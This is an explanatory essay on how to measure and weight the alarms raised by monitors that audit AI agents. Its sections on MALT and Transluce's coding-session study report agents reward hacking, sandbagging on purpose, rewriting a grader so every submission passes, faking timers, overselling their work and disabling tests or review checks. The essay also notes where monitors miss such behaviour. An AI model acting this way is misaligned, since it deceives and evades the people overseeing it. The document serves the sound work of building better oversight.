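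A single real fault can also set off several alarms, which distorts the count of real detections. For example, if one agent writes a wrong figure into the shared notes and three teammates use it, a monitor may report all four agents. If each of the 80 failed runs caught in the original example sets off three alarms and each of the 90 false-alarm runs sets off one, 240 of 330 alarms are real, a precision of 73%, although only 47% of the flagged runs failed. If instead each false-alarm run sets off three alarms and each failed run sets off one, the precision per alarm is 23%. Operators can avoid this distortion by merging alarms from the same fault before counting or scoring them.

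### MALT and the 2026 auditors

In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to find out what a swarm of AI agents had done when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 to have AI models read them. METR then warned that the models might have made errors nobody had caught, and that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

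Hall and Thompson measured how good such auditors are by repeating a test that METR had published in October 2025. The test uses MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts in which single agents, not teams, work on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 of them benign. The rest contained behaviour that could spoil an evaluation, mainly of two types:

- Reward hacking is getting a good score by exploiting the task in an unintended way. MALT has 103 examples, and all of them arose without prompting.
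- Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. METR found almost no natural examples, so it told a model to sabotage its work or hold back, and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the first one's reasoning.

A monitor reads each transcript in chunks and gives a score from 0 to 10. METR compared monitors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, about as much as its staff had time to review during an evaluation. Its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. A year later, Hall and Thompson ran two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, alongside GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Newer models therefore caught most of the reward hacking that the earlier monitors had missed, but made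 little difference on sandbagging. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's nearly unchanged so that the results would be comparable.

Every auditor caught one case in which o3, an OpenAI model, had to write a system for solving programming problems. The model found that its code shared a package library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission passed. In METR's original test, however, one monitor, o4-mini, missed an equally blatant case. An agent that had to speed up a program instead altered the clock so that time seemed to pass a thousand times more slowly. The monitor gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

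The sandbagging result is weaker evidence than the reward-hacking one. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious, and that real sandbagging might look just like the work of a weaker model. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitors also made them worse at detecting sandbagging, but made little difference for reward hacking. An agent that kept its intentions out of its reasoning would probably be harder to catch than the ones in MALT.

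Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, precision depends heavily on the base rate. With METR's recall figures and the numbers of examples in MALT, about 64% of the reward-hacking alarms would be real, compared with 96% of the sandbagging alarms. Precision is higher for sandbagging, even though the monitors are worse at detecting it, because MALT has about fifteen times as many examples of it as of reward hacking. METR says the frequencies in MALT are not a meaningful guide to how often these behaviours occur. If 1 run in 100 contained the behaviour, an auditor with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a precision of 14%.

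Wrong labels can also distort the false-alarm rate. Besides the reviewed transcripts, MALT has 8,229 that METR presumes to be benign, and METR estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect monitor tested on these transcripts would seem to have a false-alarm rate of about 6%, because each misbehaving run it correctly flagged would count as a false alarm. METR largely avoids this problem by reporting its monitoring results only on the reviewed transcripts.

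Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case of bad behaviour, because lowering the threshold produces many more false alarms. They consider the same models extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is on average, where missing some cases matters less.

### From detections back to real failures

An operator can estimate how many runs really failed without knowing which alarms are real. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. The flagged share of runs consists of true detections and false alarms:

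flagged share = recall × real share + false-alarm rate × (1 − real share)

Solving this for the real share, meaning the share of runs that really failed, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

real share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The example monitor flags 17% of runs, so the estimated failure rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%, which is correct. If 10% of 1,000 runs failed and the monitor catches 80% of failures, then about 80 of its 170 alarms are real.

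The correction works only if the recall and false-alarm rate are right for the runs in question, and it is much more sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate than to errors in recall. The next table shows the estimates an operator would get if they set the example monitor's false-alarm rate one percentage point too low or too high. The true rate is 10%.

| Runs that really fail | Flagged share | Estimate assuming 9% | Estimate assuming 10% | Estimate assuming 11% |
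|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17.0% | 11.3% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 10.7% | 2.4% | 1.0% | −0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.07% | 1.5% | 0.1% | −1.3% |

The error is between 1 and 1.5 percentage points in every row, which is tolerable when 10% of runs fail. When 1 in 1,000 fails, the estimate can be fifteen times too high, or negative, which is impossible for a failure rate. Rounding a negative estimate up to zero would be worse, because it would look like a finding that nothing had failed.

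A mistake about recall distorts the estimate less. If the operator believes recall is 70% when it is 80%, the estimate rises from 10% to 11.7% in the top row and from 1.0% to 1.2% in the middle row. Both estimates are too high by the same proportion. But the method only works if recall is well above the false-alarm rate. The behaviour detector that caught 4.8% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag about 5% of runs however many of them failed, so its alarms can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

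This limits what auditors can do even for the purpose Hall and Thompson recommend. MALT's 1,014 reviewed benign transcripts are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 1.3 percentage points. With a recall of 80%, that uncertainty alone can shift the estimated share of runs with a given behaviour by almost 2 points in either direction. An auditor of this quality could distinguish a share of 20% from 10%, but not 1% from zero. The uncertainty grows if the new runs differ from those used to measure the false-alarm rate.

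For rare failures, it is usually better to have people check a random sample of the alarms, which measures precision directly and doesn't require the false-alarm rate. The real share of failures is then the flagged share times the precision, divided by the recall. When 1 run in 100 fails, the example monitor flags 10.7% of runs, and a check of 400 alarms would find about 30 real ones. The estimate would be 1%, give or take about 0.35 points. This method takes reviewers' time and requires a known recall. To find out how many failures the monitor missed, somebody also has to read runs that raised no alarm.

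### A judge in production that missed most defects

Some monitors in actual use miss most failures, so their reports understate the number of failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a single agent that takes food and drink orders for South-East Asian brands. They tested it on synthetic conversations in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand, each with five to nine customer turns. A language-model judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. The researchers compared the gate's results with what people found by reading the transcripts and the agent's tool calls.

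In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the gate caught two of them (22%). With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing. The "one in five" in the title is a pooled estimate of about 18%, which Zhang, Wang and Lei offer only as an order of magnitude because they did not count the same things in every batch.

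The gate's failures came mostly from the way the system was built. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's scores or notes. But in a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the shopping cart or the step where customers confirm their order. The judge had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

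Zhang, Wang and Lei recommend giving the judge the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. This would probably raise recall, but it might cause many false alarms. In a separate check, two people independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's notes. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a combined total of 16 different conversations, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets are similar, most of the notes were on conversations in which neither reader found a defect. The readers may have missed some defects, since each caught some that the other did not. Nobody has measured the precision of the notes.

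The judge's recall also varied with the type of problem. It was highest for problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, and poor for problems that depended on how several turns related to each other. For example, one customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a monitor has to compare the allergy with the items in the cart. The test conversations deliberately included many such situations, so the gate might do better on ordinary traffic. Recall measured on one mix of failures can therefore give the wrong correction for another.

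Zhang, Wang and Lei applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to show how far a reported failure rate might be from the true rate. If a gate with a recall of 20% flags 10% of conversations and never raises a false alarm, the true share of conversations with failures is 50%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it is 33%. These figures are illustrations, because the researchers didn't measure the false-alarm rate and their recall figure counts recurring problems, not conversations.

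When the gate flags nothing, the correction gives zero or a negative number, whatever the real failure rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that a reported failure rate of 0% gives no information about the real rate unless people have also checked some conversations. That is right for this gate, whose recall in the batch of 100 may have been zero. A reported rate of 0% is more informative when the monitor's recall is known. If the gate were known to catch 20% of bad conversations and flagged none in a batch of 100, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 15% were bad.

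The human findings also had to be filtered. In the largest batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a verifier instructed to refute each one confirmed 85 (58%).

### Misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

Most of the base rates so far have been hypothetical or set by the design of an experiment. In August 2026, Selena Zhang and the Docent team at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an attempt to measure how often coding agents misbehave in real use. The study covers about 8,600 sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. In some of the sessions an orchestrator directed other agents, but Transluce doesn't report separate rates for teams.

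Claude Opus 5 judged each session for two behaviours. Overselling means telling the user that the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without permission, for example by disabling a test. The judge also decided whether a case was severe, which required serious consequences or flagrant conduct.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat: all cases | SWE-chat: severe | Transluce's sessions: all cases | Transluce's sessions: severe |
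|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

These are the shares the judge flagged, and how close they are to the real shares depends on its errors. Transluce focused on avoiding false alarms among the severe cases. The team tested the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, read some of those rated severe, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set, and rewrote the instructions. After several rounds, it had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case against each severe flag, then decide whether to overturn it. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again. The final instructions require the judge to have strong evidence before calling a case severe and to treat anything unknown as not severe.

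This makes the severe flags more credible but does much less to find missed cases. Transluce says its judges had more trouble spotting omissions, such as a required review that an agent never started, because doing so means checking the whole transcript. The milder cases, which make up most of the totals, received less scrutiny than the severe ones.

Transluce gives no recall or false-alarm rate for the judge, so the Rogan–Gladen correction can only show what different values would imply. Suppose the judge catches 80% of sessions with severe monitor evasion. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions, the 1.9% flagged in SWE-chat implies a real share of 2.3%. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, the real share is 1.1% and about half of the flags are false. At a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, there might be no real cases.

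Transluce's own sessions make the last two possibilities less likely. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions would have flagged about 37 of the 3,671 sessions that Transluce checked for monitor evasion, but the actual judge flagged at most one. This isn't conclusive, because the two collections differ. Many coding sessions involve no required review or test, so they contain nothing to evade and little that could cause a false alarm. In SWE-chat, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. The 1.9% rate is therefore a poor forecast for any particular team, because a team's rate will depend on how many checks its agents have to pass.

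Some flags would be disputable even with the whole record. One agent repeatedly merged its work by overriding the protection on the main copy of the code, and the user then asked it to commit more changes. Transluce notes that such users may have found it convenient to skip the usual process.

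## Weighting detections by how much they matter

### Why a raw count misleads

In SWE-chat, Transluce's judge flagged 34.7% of sessions for overselling, but only 1.8% as severe. If a new version of the agents halved the mild cases and doubled the severe ones, the flagged share would drop to about 20%, which would look like a large improvement.

Minor errors also make up much of the total in agent teams. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators label the errors in 148 agent runs. Most of the runs came from a manager agent working with a search agent, and the rest came from a single coding agent. Of the 841 errors, 353 (42%) were badly formatted output or failures to follow an instruction, and the annotators rated about 44% of these as low-impact. Failed calls to outside services were rare, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that these can be catastrophic because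 agents often can't recover from them.

Two systems can fail equally often but do very different amounts of harm. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 language models (single models, not agents) 10,000 factual questions each and scored every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the answers wrong. Among their more serious errors, the number at or above a given severity fell by a factor of about 4.5 with each extra point for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral, so a larger share of DeepSeek's serious errors were very serious.

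Mild errors were also a poor guide to the number of severe ones. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard questions. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17.

### Severity and confidence

To weight a detection, an operator needs separate estimates of its severity and of the probability that it is real, but some tools confuse the two. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, includes a detector in which a language model looks for failures in a run and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. The toolkit's documentation suggests using the detector to "filter by severity" by setting a minimum confidence of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. But the detector's output has no field for severity, so raising the minimum keeps the failures with the highest confidence, however trivial they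 are.

*AgentHER* (2026), a method for relabelling failed agent runs, has a similar problem in its rule-based mode. Its severity score starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 for each failure-related keyword found in the run, up to a maximum of 1. The number of keywords measures evidence of failure rather than harm, so a run that contains several keywords for one harmless timeout could score higher than a run in which a single line records a deleted database.

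A monitor can easily be more confident about a minor failure than a serious one. A badly formatted heading is visible in the text, so a monitor can identify it with near certainty. Whether a command to delete a database is a failure may depend on whether the database is a test copy, or whether the user asked for the deletion, and the log may not show either.

### Expected loss

The basic way to combine the two estimates is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss:

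weight = probability that the detection is real × loss if it is real

The loss can be measured in money, hours of repair work or any other unit, as long as a loss of 10 is ten times as bad as a loss of 1. A monitor might report a formatting slip, work that two agents both did, and a command that may destroy a database.

| Detection | Probability of being real | Loss if real | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
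| Formatting slip | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Duplicated work | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Destructive database command | 0.1 | 500 | 50 |

A reviewer should check the database command first, even though nine out of ten such alarms are false. Sorting by confidence would put it last, and the Strands detector would drop it even at its lowest threshold.

New information about the database command can change the ranking:

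| What the operator learns | Probability of being real | Loss if real | Weight | Rank among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | First |
| A recent backup exists | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | Second |
| The database is a test copy | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | Third |
| The user almost certainly asked for the deletion | 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | Third |

Without such information, the order is robust to errors in the estimates. If the loss is 500, the database command stays first unless its probability is below 0.6%, and it drops to last only below 0.19%. If the probability is 10%, the command stays first unless the loss is below 30, and it drops to last only below 9.5. Rough estimates are often good enough to decide what to look at first, but whether to act on an alarm also depends on the downsides of acting.

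The probability assigned to a detection has to match how often such detections turn out to be real. A language model's stated confidence of 0.9 meets this requirement only if about nine in ten detections with that score are real failures. The precision people measure by checking a sample of similar alarms is a safer figure.

### Severity-weighted recall

Ordinary recall counts every real failure once. Severity-weighted recall counts each failure in proportion to its loss:

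severity-weighted recall = total loss from the real failures detected / total loss from all real failures

Suppose a team's runs contain 90 minor failures with a loss of 1 each and 10 severe failures with a loss of 50 each, for a total loss of 590.

| Monitor | Minor failures caught | Severe failures caught | Recall | Severity-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 90/590 = 15% |
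| B | 45 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 54% | 495/590 = 84% |

Monitor B has the higher severity-weighted recall whenever a severe failure is more than five times as bad as a minor one, so the operator doesn't need an exact figure for the loss.

Severity-weighted recall is less certain than ordinary recall because it depends mostly on the ten severe failures. If monitor B had caught eight of them instead of nine, its severity-weighted recall would be 75%. A monitor that catches nine out of ten could plausibly have a long-run recall on severe failures anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

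The list of real failures may also be incomplete. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates AI agents that search for security holes, points out that a realistic target may have holes nobody knows about. It recommends that experts regularly review findings that match nothing on the list and add the real ones. In the example, adding one previously unknown severe failure that monitor B missed would lower its severity-weighted recall from 84% to 77%.

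Severity-weighted recall also leaves out false alarms, so a monitor could score 100% by flagging everything. Reporting only severe findings doesn't remove the trade-off between recall and false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) re-graded AI auditors' findings under four severity rules, and both recall and the false-alarm rate changed with the rule. The paper therefore always reports its main auditor's 30% recall together with the corresponding 16% false-alarm rate.

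### Low, medium and high

Estimating every loss as a number is hard, so many systems use a few ordered levels instead. People can assign levels quickly, but the levels show only which loss is worse, not by how much. Adding or multiplying them therefore has no defined meaning, as Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*.

Adding up failures requires turning severity levels into numbers, and the choice of numbers can decide the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent's rule violations a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, gives each type of failure a fixed penalty between 0.3 and 1. In both cases the worst failure counts at most four times as much as the mildest. If minor failures had a weight of 0.25 and severe ones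 a weight of 1, monitor A would have a severity-weighted recall of 69% and monitor B 62%, even though monitor A missed every severe failure.

Severity levels may also lack a definition. Deshpande and colleagues had annotators rate the impact of each error as low, medium or high. Their rubric explains every point on four other scales, including reliability and security, but not these three levels. In the sample answer they gave to the tested models, an agent states the wind speed in Paris without checking it, and the error is rated high impact. That may be right if someone needed to know the wind speed, but it would be too harsh for a passing remark. The benchmark's main scores measure whether a model finds the type and location of each error, and don't take impact into account.

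A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority to each combination of severity and frequency. Krisper retells an example from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), in which one source spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times the leak. Under a US military standard, both would arguably count as frequent, but the small spills get a medium priority because each one is negligible, while the weekly leak gets a high priority.

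Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. Agent failures may well follow this pattern, since formatting slips are common and deleted databases are rare. But the problem may be smaller in practice than in theory. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, applied a matrix to 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The low-risk category covered a thousandfold range of calculated risk, but every infection in the medium category carried more risk than any in the low one. The matrix ranked risks in the wrong order only when they added artificial data points that followed the same trend. They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

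Using fewer levels loses information. When Wang reduced the severity scale from nine levels to five, the resulting ranking of models by error severity correlated only weakly with the original ranking (0.16).

### The risk priority number

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a product or process can fail and decide which to fix first. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000.

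Very different failures can have the same risk priority number. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares two that both score 120, each with an occurrence rating of 6. The first has a severity of 10 and a detection rating of 2, so it threatens someone's life but is easy to detect. The second has a severity of 2 and a detection rating of 10, so customers would hardly notice it, but it is very hard to detect. According to *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018), 24 combinations of ratings give 120.

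The same small change in a rating can also have very different effects on the risk priority number, one of several technical flaws listed in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). Raising one rating by a point adds 1 to the product if the other two ratings are both 1, and 100 if they are both 10.

The detection rating also makes the risk priority number less useful for ranking alarms. The rating helps engineers decide which failures need a new check, but once a monitor has raised an alarm, it no longer matters how hard the failure was to detect. The operator needs to know how likely the alarm is to be real, and the risk priority number doesn't include that.

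In 2019, a joint handbook from the American and German car industries introduced an alternative called Action Priority, a lookup table that gives the most weight to severity, less to occurrence and the least to detection. It gives Barsalou's life-threatening failure a high priority and the barely noticeable one a low priority. But a failure with a severity of 8 still gets a low priority if its occurrence rating is 1. Engineers can use these priorities to decide what to work on first, but like other levels, they can't be added up.

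### The case against monitoring by averages

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, June 2026) argues against judging agents by average scores. Easy and frequent cases dominate an average, so a system with 87% average accuracy may do well on routine tasks but fail unpredictably on the complex ones that carry the most risk. The paper proposes sorting findings into four severity levels. Catastrophic findings halt automatic processing, critical ones go to a person, marginal ones are sampled occasionally, and software handles negligible ones.

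The approach was tested on 220 runs of a multi-stage system that checks financial documents for an audit. The documents were synthetic, and the system had known defects. Its monitors produced 10,453 findings, of which 243 were critical and went to people. However, 220 of those critical findings came from a fault in the test, which had counted hidden files as documents the system should have processed. The monitors also responded the same way to runs with planted errors as to clean runs. The severity levels greatly reduced the number of findings for people to read, but the test gives no evidence that the levels help people find mistakes in the audit work.

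The test sorted findings by severity alone. The full method also includes how likely a failure is and how much of the system it affects, but Boston and colleagues couldn't estimate these from a single test system. Estimating the likelihood would have helped, because once a reviewer had traced one of the 220 findings to the hidden files, the others would have had almost no weight.

The objection to averages is weaker for expected loss, which weights each failure by its size. But expected loss is still an average, so it treats a 10% chance of losing 500 as no worse than fifty certain losses of 1. An operator who could absorb fifty small losses but not one large one would prefer the small losses. Rabanser and colleagues also calculate risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99%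 of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time would still have a good average. They instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

### Several alarms with one cause

In the audit test, the system read every document as an invoice. This single defect produced 10,057 of the 10,453 findings, and one repair would remove them all. If each of these findings had a weight of 1 and each critical finding a weight of 100, the defect would outweigh the 23 genuine critical findings by more than four to one.

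The operator should assign one probability and one loss to each group of alarms with the same cause, and has to base the loss on the number of harms rather than the number of alarms. In the earlier example, three teammates use a wrong figure from the shared notes and the monitor reports all four agents. If each alarm has a probability of 0.6 and a loss of 5, the four weights add up to 12. That total is right if each agent puts the figure in an invoice to a different customer, because there are four losses. If all four agents are working on the same report, there is only one wrong figure to correct, and the weight should be 3.

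Evaluators of agents avoid double counting in different ways. Conde and colleagues match each known security hole to at most one report, so an agent gets credit for it only once. Rabanser and colleagues count only the worst violation in each task, so ten severe violations in a task count the same as one. When the Strands detector reads a long run in overlapping pieces and finds the same failure twice, it keeps the higher confidence score. This can overstate the probability that the failure occurred, because the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high.

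Another tool from Strands Agents looks for causal links between failures. It labels each failure as primary (the original problem), secondary (a direct result of a primary failure) or tertiary (a result of a secondary failure). The documentation recommends fixing primary failures first because the others often disappear with them. That order makes sense for repairs, but an operator who has to respond immediately may need to start with the consequences, for example by stopping a wrong payment before correcting the note that led to it.

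Merging alarms too freely can hide failures. If two agents each delete a database and the monitor combines the two alarms because they look alike, an operator might restore one database and close the case. Listing every affected agent and location in the merged alarm makes this mistake less likely.

### Harm that grows as an error spreads

The loss from an error in a team also depends on how far the error has spread and how much further it will spread if nobody stops it. Suppose each agent that relies on an error adds 1 to the loss, and each agent passes its work to two others. If each recipient has a 40% chance of using the error without noticing, the expected number of newly affected agents shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each handover, and the expected total loss never exceeds 5. If the chance is 60%, the number grows by a factor of 1.2 at each handover, and the expected total loss reaches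 about 10 after five handovers and keeps rising as long as there are more agents to affect. Counting only the immediate damage would give a loss of 1 in both cases.

By the same reasoning, an error in a plan that the lead sends to the whole team should count for more than the same error in one agent's private notes. But not every error spreads, and the successful runs that Huang and colleagues studied contained many harmless errors. The analysis tool from Strands Agents records whether a failure ended the task, lowered the quality of the result, forced a different strategy, left the agent with a wrong understanding of the situation, or stayed contained. An operator could use these records to estimate how often each type of error spreads, and set the losses for future alarms accordingly.

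### Mistakes in the severity rating

In Wang's study of factual errors, language models rated severity less consistently than people did. Agreement between two model judges scoring the same answer was 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 between human experts. An audit found that 33.5% of the answers that model judges gave a middling score of 2 were less serious than that, compared with 13.7% for human raters. Yet the model judges ranked 15 models by the severity of their errors in much the same order as the human raters did (a correlation of 0.89). Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but the weight of an alarm may depend on just one rating.

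If a judge doubles every loss, the ranking of the alarms stays the same. Overrating only some of the minor failures does more damage, because there are so many of them. Suppose a judge mistakes some of the 90 minor failures in the earlier example for severe ones, and monitor B catches half of the misjudged failures. Once the judge has overrated 17 of the 90, monitor A has the higher severity-weighted recall, although it catches none of the truly severe failures.

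Sometimes nobody can know the severity in advance. Cox argues that people can't objectively sort uncertain consequences into severity categories, and that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings. For instance, a deleted file might have a 90% chance of being in a backup, with a loss of 5, and a 10% chance of being the only copy, with a loss of 1,000. The weight should use the average loss, which is 104.5, because someone who rates only the most likely outcome would call the deletion minor.

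*ContractBench* gives each type of failure a fixed weight, which removes the need to judge every case separately. But a wrong value then gets the same weight whether it appears in a heading or a payment.

### Very unlikely catastrophes

A serious objection to weighting by expected loss is that a large enough loss can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. Suppose a monitor reports a 1 in 10,000 chance that an agent's message will lead to a loss of 1,000,000. The weight is 100, twice that of the database command. Checking the probability is impractical because it would take tens of thousands of similar alarms to find a few real ones, and the loss is also a guess. The problem gets worse if the monitor has learned in training to produce alarming findings, as Rosu and Wang's early auditors did. Reviewers could then face so many speculative disasters that they never reach the database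 command.

Ignoring small probabilities would be dangerous, since catching rare disasters is one of the main reasons to have a monitor. A more moderate approach is to cap the loss. With a cap of 1,000, the weight of the speculative alarm falls from 100 to 0.1, below even that of the formatting slip. But a cap makes all losses above it count the same. An alarm with an even chance of losing 1,000,000 would have a weight of 500, the same as one with an even chance of losing 1,000.

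With separate queues, reviewers don't have to weigh catastrophes against minor failures. Possible catastrophes go to a reviewer who has a fixed amount of time for them, and the remaining alarms are ranked only against each other. Boston and colleagues' severity levels work similarly. A separate queue still needs a minimum standard of evidence, or it can fill with false alarms, as theirs did with the 220 findings about hidden files.

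Operators can also report counts beside the weights. The three detections in the first example have a total weight of about 54, but the total alone doesn't show that 50 of it comes from one alarm that is probably false. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for programs that scan code for security holes, gives separate results for critical, high, medium and low severity as well as overall scores. For monitors A and B, a similar breakdown would show that A caught every minor failure and no severe ones, while B caught half of the minor failures and nine of the ten severe ones. Readers could then compare the monitors using their own judgment of how much worse a severe failure is.

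## Where to set the alarm threshold

### The cost rule

The best threshold for a monitor depends on the costs of its two kinds of mistake. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a run contains a real failure. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is then a mistake only if the run is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Silence is a mistake only if the run has failed, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

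p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the alarm threshold is a 1/2 probability of failure. If a miss is 15 times as bad, the threshold is 1/16, or 6.25%. Of 16 runs exactly at that threshold, on average 15 are sound and one has failed. Flagging all 16 raises 15 false alarms and prevents one miss, so the total harm is the same as if none were flagged.

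Most of the loss from a miss comes from the failure itself, so more severe failures get lower thresholds. The table applies the rule to the three detections from the discussion of expected loss, counting a false alarm as a loss of 10 on the same scale. The last column drops the assumption that correct alarms cause no loss.

| Detection | Probability of being real | Loss if real | Threshold if correct alarms are free | Threshold if every alarm costs 10 |
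|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting slip | 95% | 1 | 91% | None |
| Duplicated work | 60% | 5 | 67% | None |
| Destructive database command | 10% | 500 | 2% | 2% |

If handling a correct alarm counts as no loss, the monitor should report the formatting slip, which is odd when reading an alarm is a loss ten times as large as the slip itself. In practice, somebody has to deal with every alarm, real or not. If doing so counts as a loss of r and prevents the whole loss L, an alarm is worth raising when p × L is greater than r. Since p × L is the expected loss, the figure that ranks the alarms also shows which ones are worth raising. Only the database command qualifies, with an expected loss of 50 against an r of 10. If a response prevents only part of the loss, the threshold rises in proportion, and if it prevents nothing, as with a message already sent, no probability is high enough to justify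 an alarm.

### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

Like expected loss, the rule needs calibrated probabilities, which match how often the detections turn out to be real. Suppose a monitor gives a probability of 10% to cases of which only 1% are real. With a threshold of 1/16, it would flag all of them, and the operator would get 99 false alarms for each miss prevented, even though a miss is only as bad as 15 false alarms.

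Low thresholds are also hard to check. To use a threshold of 1/16, an operator has to distinguish cases with a 3% chance of failure from cases with an 8% chance. In a sample of 100 cases with a true failure rate of 6%, a reviewer might easily find from 2 to 11 failures.

A monitor also loses its calibration when the base rate changes. An alarm from the example monitor has a 47% chance of being real when 1 run in 10 fails, 7.5% when 1 in 100 fails, and 0.8% when 1 in 1,000 fails. If a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is worth raising when the chance of failure is above 6.25%, which is true in the first two cases but not the third. When 1 run in 10 fails, every run is above that threshold before the monitor examines it, so without a monitor the operator should check every run. The monitor is useful there mainly because the operator can skip the runs it doesn't flag, each of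 which has only a 2.4% chance of having failed.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates two properties of a detector. Sensitivity is how well it distinguishes failures from successes. The criterion is how much evidence it needs before it reports a failure. Moving the threshold changes the criterion but not the sensitivity.

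The usual formulas assume that the scores of failures and successes follow two normal distributions with the same spread:

sensitivity d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means the monitor is biased against reporting failures, and a negative c means it is biased toward reporting them. The example monitor has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22.

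The next table keeps d′ at 2.12 and varies the criterion. It covers 1,000 runs, 100 of which fail, and gives each false alarm a weight of 1.

| Criterion | Recall | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 (strict) | 51% | 2% | 49 | 16 | 65 | 751 |
| 0.22 (original) | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 | 110 | 390 |
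| −0.24 (lenient) | 90% | 21% | 10 | 185 | 195 | 335 |

The strict setting is best when a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, and the lenient one is best when a miss is 15 times as bad. Changing the threshold is enough to fix a monitor with the wrong criterion, but a monitor with low sensitivity needs better evidence or a better model.

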